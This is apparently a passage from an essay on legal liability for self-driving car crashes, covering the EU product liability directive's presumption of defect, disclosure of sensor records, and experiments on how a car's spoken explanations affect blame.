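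Step 4 lets a claim succeed even if nobody can explain the software. Under the directive's Recital 48, which gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, claimants need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that they face excessive difficulties. The cyclist could instead point to the video, similar crashes, and what a competent driver would have done. If the manufacturer cannot explain the turn either, it may lose because it has nothing to rebut the presumption with.

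How much the presumption helps depends partly on how certain a country's courts normally need to be. Suppose the evidence makes a defect 60% likely (an invented figure). A court that decides on the balance of probabilities would find the car defective even without the presumption. A court that normally needs to be almost certain would reject the claim without the presumption but might accept it with the presumption. Nobody yet knows how strictly judges will interpret "likely" or "excessive difficulties", because the directive does not apply yet.

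One objection is that manufacturers will sometimes pay for crashes their cars did not cause. They can reduce that risk by keeping good records. A log might show that a cyclist came out from behind a van half a second before the collision. At 40 km/h, a car travels less than six metres in that time, which is too short a distance for any car to stop.

Injured people also depend on those records, because a court can order a company to disclose only evidence it has. If the car never saved its sensor data, the right to disclosure may be of little help to them. Recording rules therefore support liability claims even though they do not require explanations.

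The United States has no equivalent presumption based on technical complexity. Claimants there can demand documents before trial, although the *Benavides* plaintiffs spent years trying to get Tesla's data. Many state courts also let a jury infer a defect from the kind of accident that does not normally happen without one, so a claimant can sometimes win without identifying the fault in the software.

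### When the reason decides the case

An explanation matters most when a car's movement could have had a good or a bad cause. Suppose a car swerves into a cyclist, and its video shows both a child stepping off the kerb and a dark shadow across the lane. Neither the video nor the steering record can show which one the car swerved to avoid. If it was the child, a court might find that the car was as safe as people were entitled to expect, but if it was the shadow, the car was probably defective.

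Suppose a self-driving car swerves into a cyclist, and its software gives the reason as "Swerving to avoid a child." This rationale would help the manufacturer's case only if there were grounds to believe it, because the software could have produced the same sentence even if a shadow caused the swerve. A court should want to see the software rerun without the child, and then without the shadow. If the car still swerves without the child but drives straight without the shadow, the rationale was wrong and the cyclist has strong evidence of a defect.

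Reasons also matter when companies divide the cost. Under the directive, the cyclist can claim the full amount from any company liable for the damage. If the carmaker pays, it may try to recover some of the money from the supplier of the camera or the planner, and both companies will want to know which part failed.

The directive therefore gives manufacturers a commercial reason to develop explanations that would stand up in court, though it doesn't require them to. It gives them little reason to improve the announcements in the cabin.

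### Experiments on blame

Legal rules leave some questions of blame to juries. American juries can divide responsibility between a driver and a company, as the *Benavides* jury did, so it matters whether the way a car explains its actions changes how ordinary people judge it after a crash.

Wallbridge, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues at Cardiff University tested how a car's manner of speaking affects those judgments. *Towards Anthropomorphising Autonomous Vehicles* reports early results from 147 people in the UK, about half of the planned 300. Each participant watched one of six 100-second animated videos, shown from the driver's seat of a fully self-driving car. The car followed a bus and began to overtake when the bus stopped, and a pedestrian stepped out in front. The video froze, and participants learned that the car had failed to stop in time and that the pedestrian had minor injuries.

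In two of the videos the car was silent. In two others it gave information and referred to itself as "vehicle", and in the last two it gave the same information in the first person and introduced itself as Avia. One video of each kind also showed a small humanoid robot that appeared to be speaking, or sat there if the car was silent. Participants then rated their trust in the car and how much they blamed the car, the pedestrian and the bus driver.

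The first-person voice made the car seem significantly warmer and caused less discomfort. The average discomfort score was 157 with the first-person voice, 206 with the impersonal one and 228 with silence. But speaking style did not significantly affect trust or how much people blamed the car (p = 0.154 for blame). The effect of style on blame may have depended on whether the robot was present, but that interaction was not significant either (p = 0.083).

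Wallbridge and colleagues think the effects will probably become significant once they have all their data. If the differences in blame between the speaking styles stayed the same with 300 people, the p-value would fall to about 0.02. But differences in the first half of a sample may be partly due to chance and often shrink as more people take part. The paper does not give the average blame for each group, so readers cannot tell whether speaking made people blame the car more or less.

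The sample of 147 people is also closer to adequate than the researchers suggest. They calculated that they needed 269 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but by the standard formula, 147 people give roughly a 75% chance of detecting a medium-sized overall effect of speaking style. A large effect on blame is therefore unlikely in this scenario, but the study could easily have missed a small one.

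The speaking car gave reasons for waiting and overtaking, so its videos can also be roughly compared with the silent ones to see whether explanations affect blame. The study cannot show whether a better or worse reason would change the blame, because both speaking versions gave the same reasons.

The closest test of whether explainability affects blame covers harm by AI systems in general. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people, in which an AI system's explainability made no difference to how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. This does not rule out an effect after a car crash, where people may hear the explanation seconds before somebody is hurt. A good follow-up would show participants the same crash with an accurate explanation, a false one, a placebic one (which gives no real information) or no explanation,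 and ask them to divide damages between the driver, the pedestrian and the company.

### Explanations that excuse and explanations that incriminate

Lima and other colleagues had earlier argued, in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), that a system which explains itself may look like an agent that deserves blame, which could shift attention away from the company that designed it. A car that announces "I did not see the cyclist" sounds like a person confessing to a mistake, but for accountability it is more useful to ask why the manufacturer released a car that could not detect cyclists reliably. The Cardiff results do not confirm this danger, but the study could not have shown blame moving away from the manufacturer, because the researchers asked only about blame for the car, the pedestrian and the bus driver.

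Technical methods can encourage the same confusion. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes measuring after an accident whether an automated system behaved as if it intended the harm. One measure, called agency, is the difference between the highest and lowest chances of a collision that the system's choices could have produced. Another, the intention quotient, locates the system's actual behaviour between those extremes:

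$$\rho = \frac{P - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

Here $P$ is the chance of a collision given how the system actually drives, and $P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$ are the chances under the safest and most dangerous driving possible. If these were 25%, 5% and 85% (invented figures), agency would be 80 percentage points and the intention quotient would be 25%. The car had plenty of opportunity to avoid the collision, but there is little sign it was trying to cause one. These measures could help investigators separate bad luck from bad driving. But a car with a low quotient can still be defective, and a jury that heard the word "intention" might judge the car instead of the people who built it.

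An explanation can also shift blame to the driver. If a Level 3 car says "Pedestrian ahead, take over" one second before a collision, the recording may make the driver look careless, even though nobody could have responded in time. People may be too ready to believe the driver was at fault. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues found that when a human and a car shared control and both made errors, people blamed the human more.

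The company also faces the opposite risk, that an explanation will be used against it as an admission. Eleven seconds before the warning in the Cardiff video, the car that speaks in the first person says, "The bus is stopping, providing me an opportunity to overtake." The researchers wrote this line to explain the manoeuvre, but a lawyer for the pedestrian could use it to argue that the software treated a stopped bus as a chance to get past, when a careful driver would have expected people to step out from behind it. In US federal courts, the hearsay rule covers statements made by people, so it would not normally exclude a sentence that software generated by itself. The lawyer would still have to show that the recording was genuine and relevant.

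Such an admission could be false. A separate sentence generator might produce "Continuing past the pedestrian" when the planner had never received the detection, making a failure to pass on information look like a decision to take a risk. The company could defend itself by proving that its explanations do not report how the car makes decisions, but it would then have to explain why it had presented them to passengers as reasons.

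Companies can avoid this problem by making explanations vague or by not storing them. Either choice would protect the company but deprive engineers and investigators of possible leads. A rule requiring cars to save every explanation they give, along with the data needed to test it, would stop companies from deleting the awkward ones, but it might also lead some companies to build cars that explain nothing.
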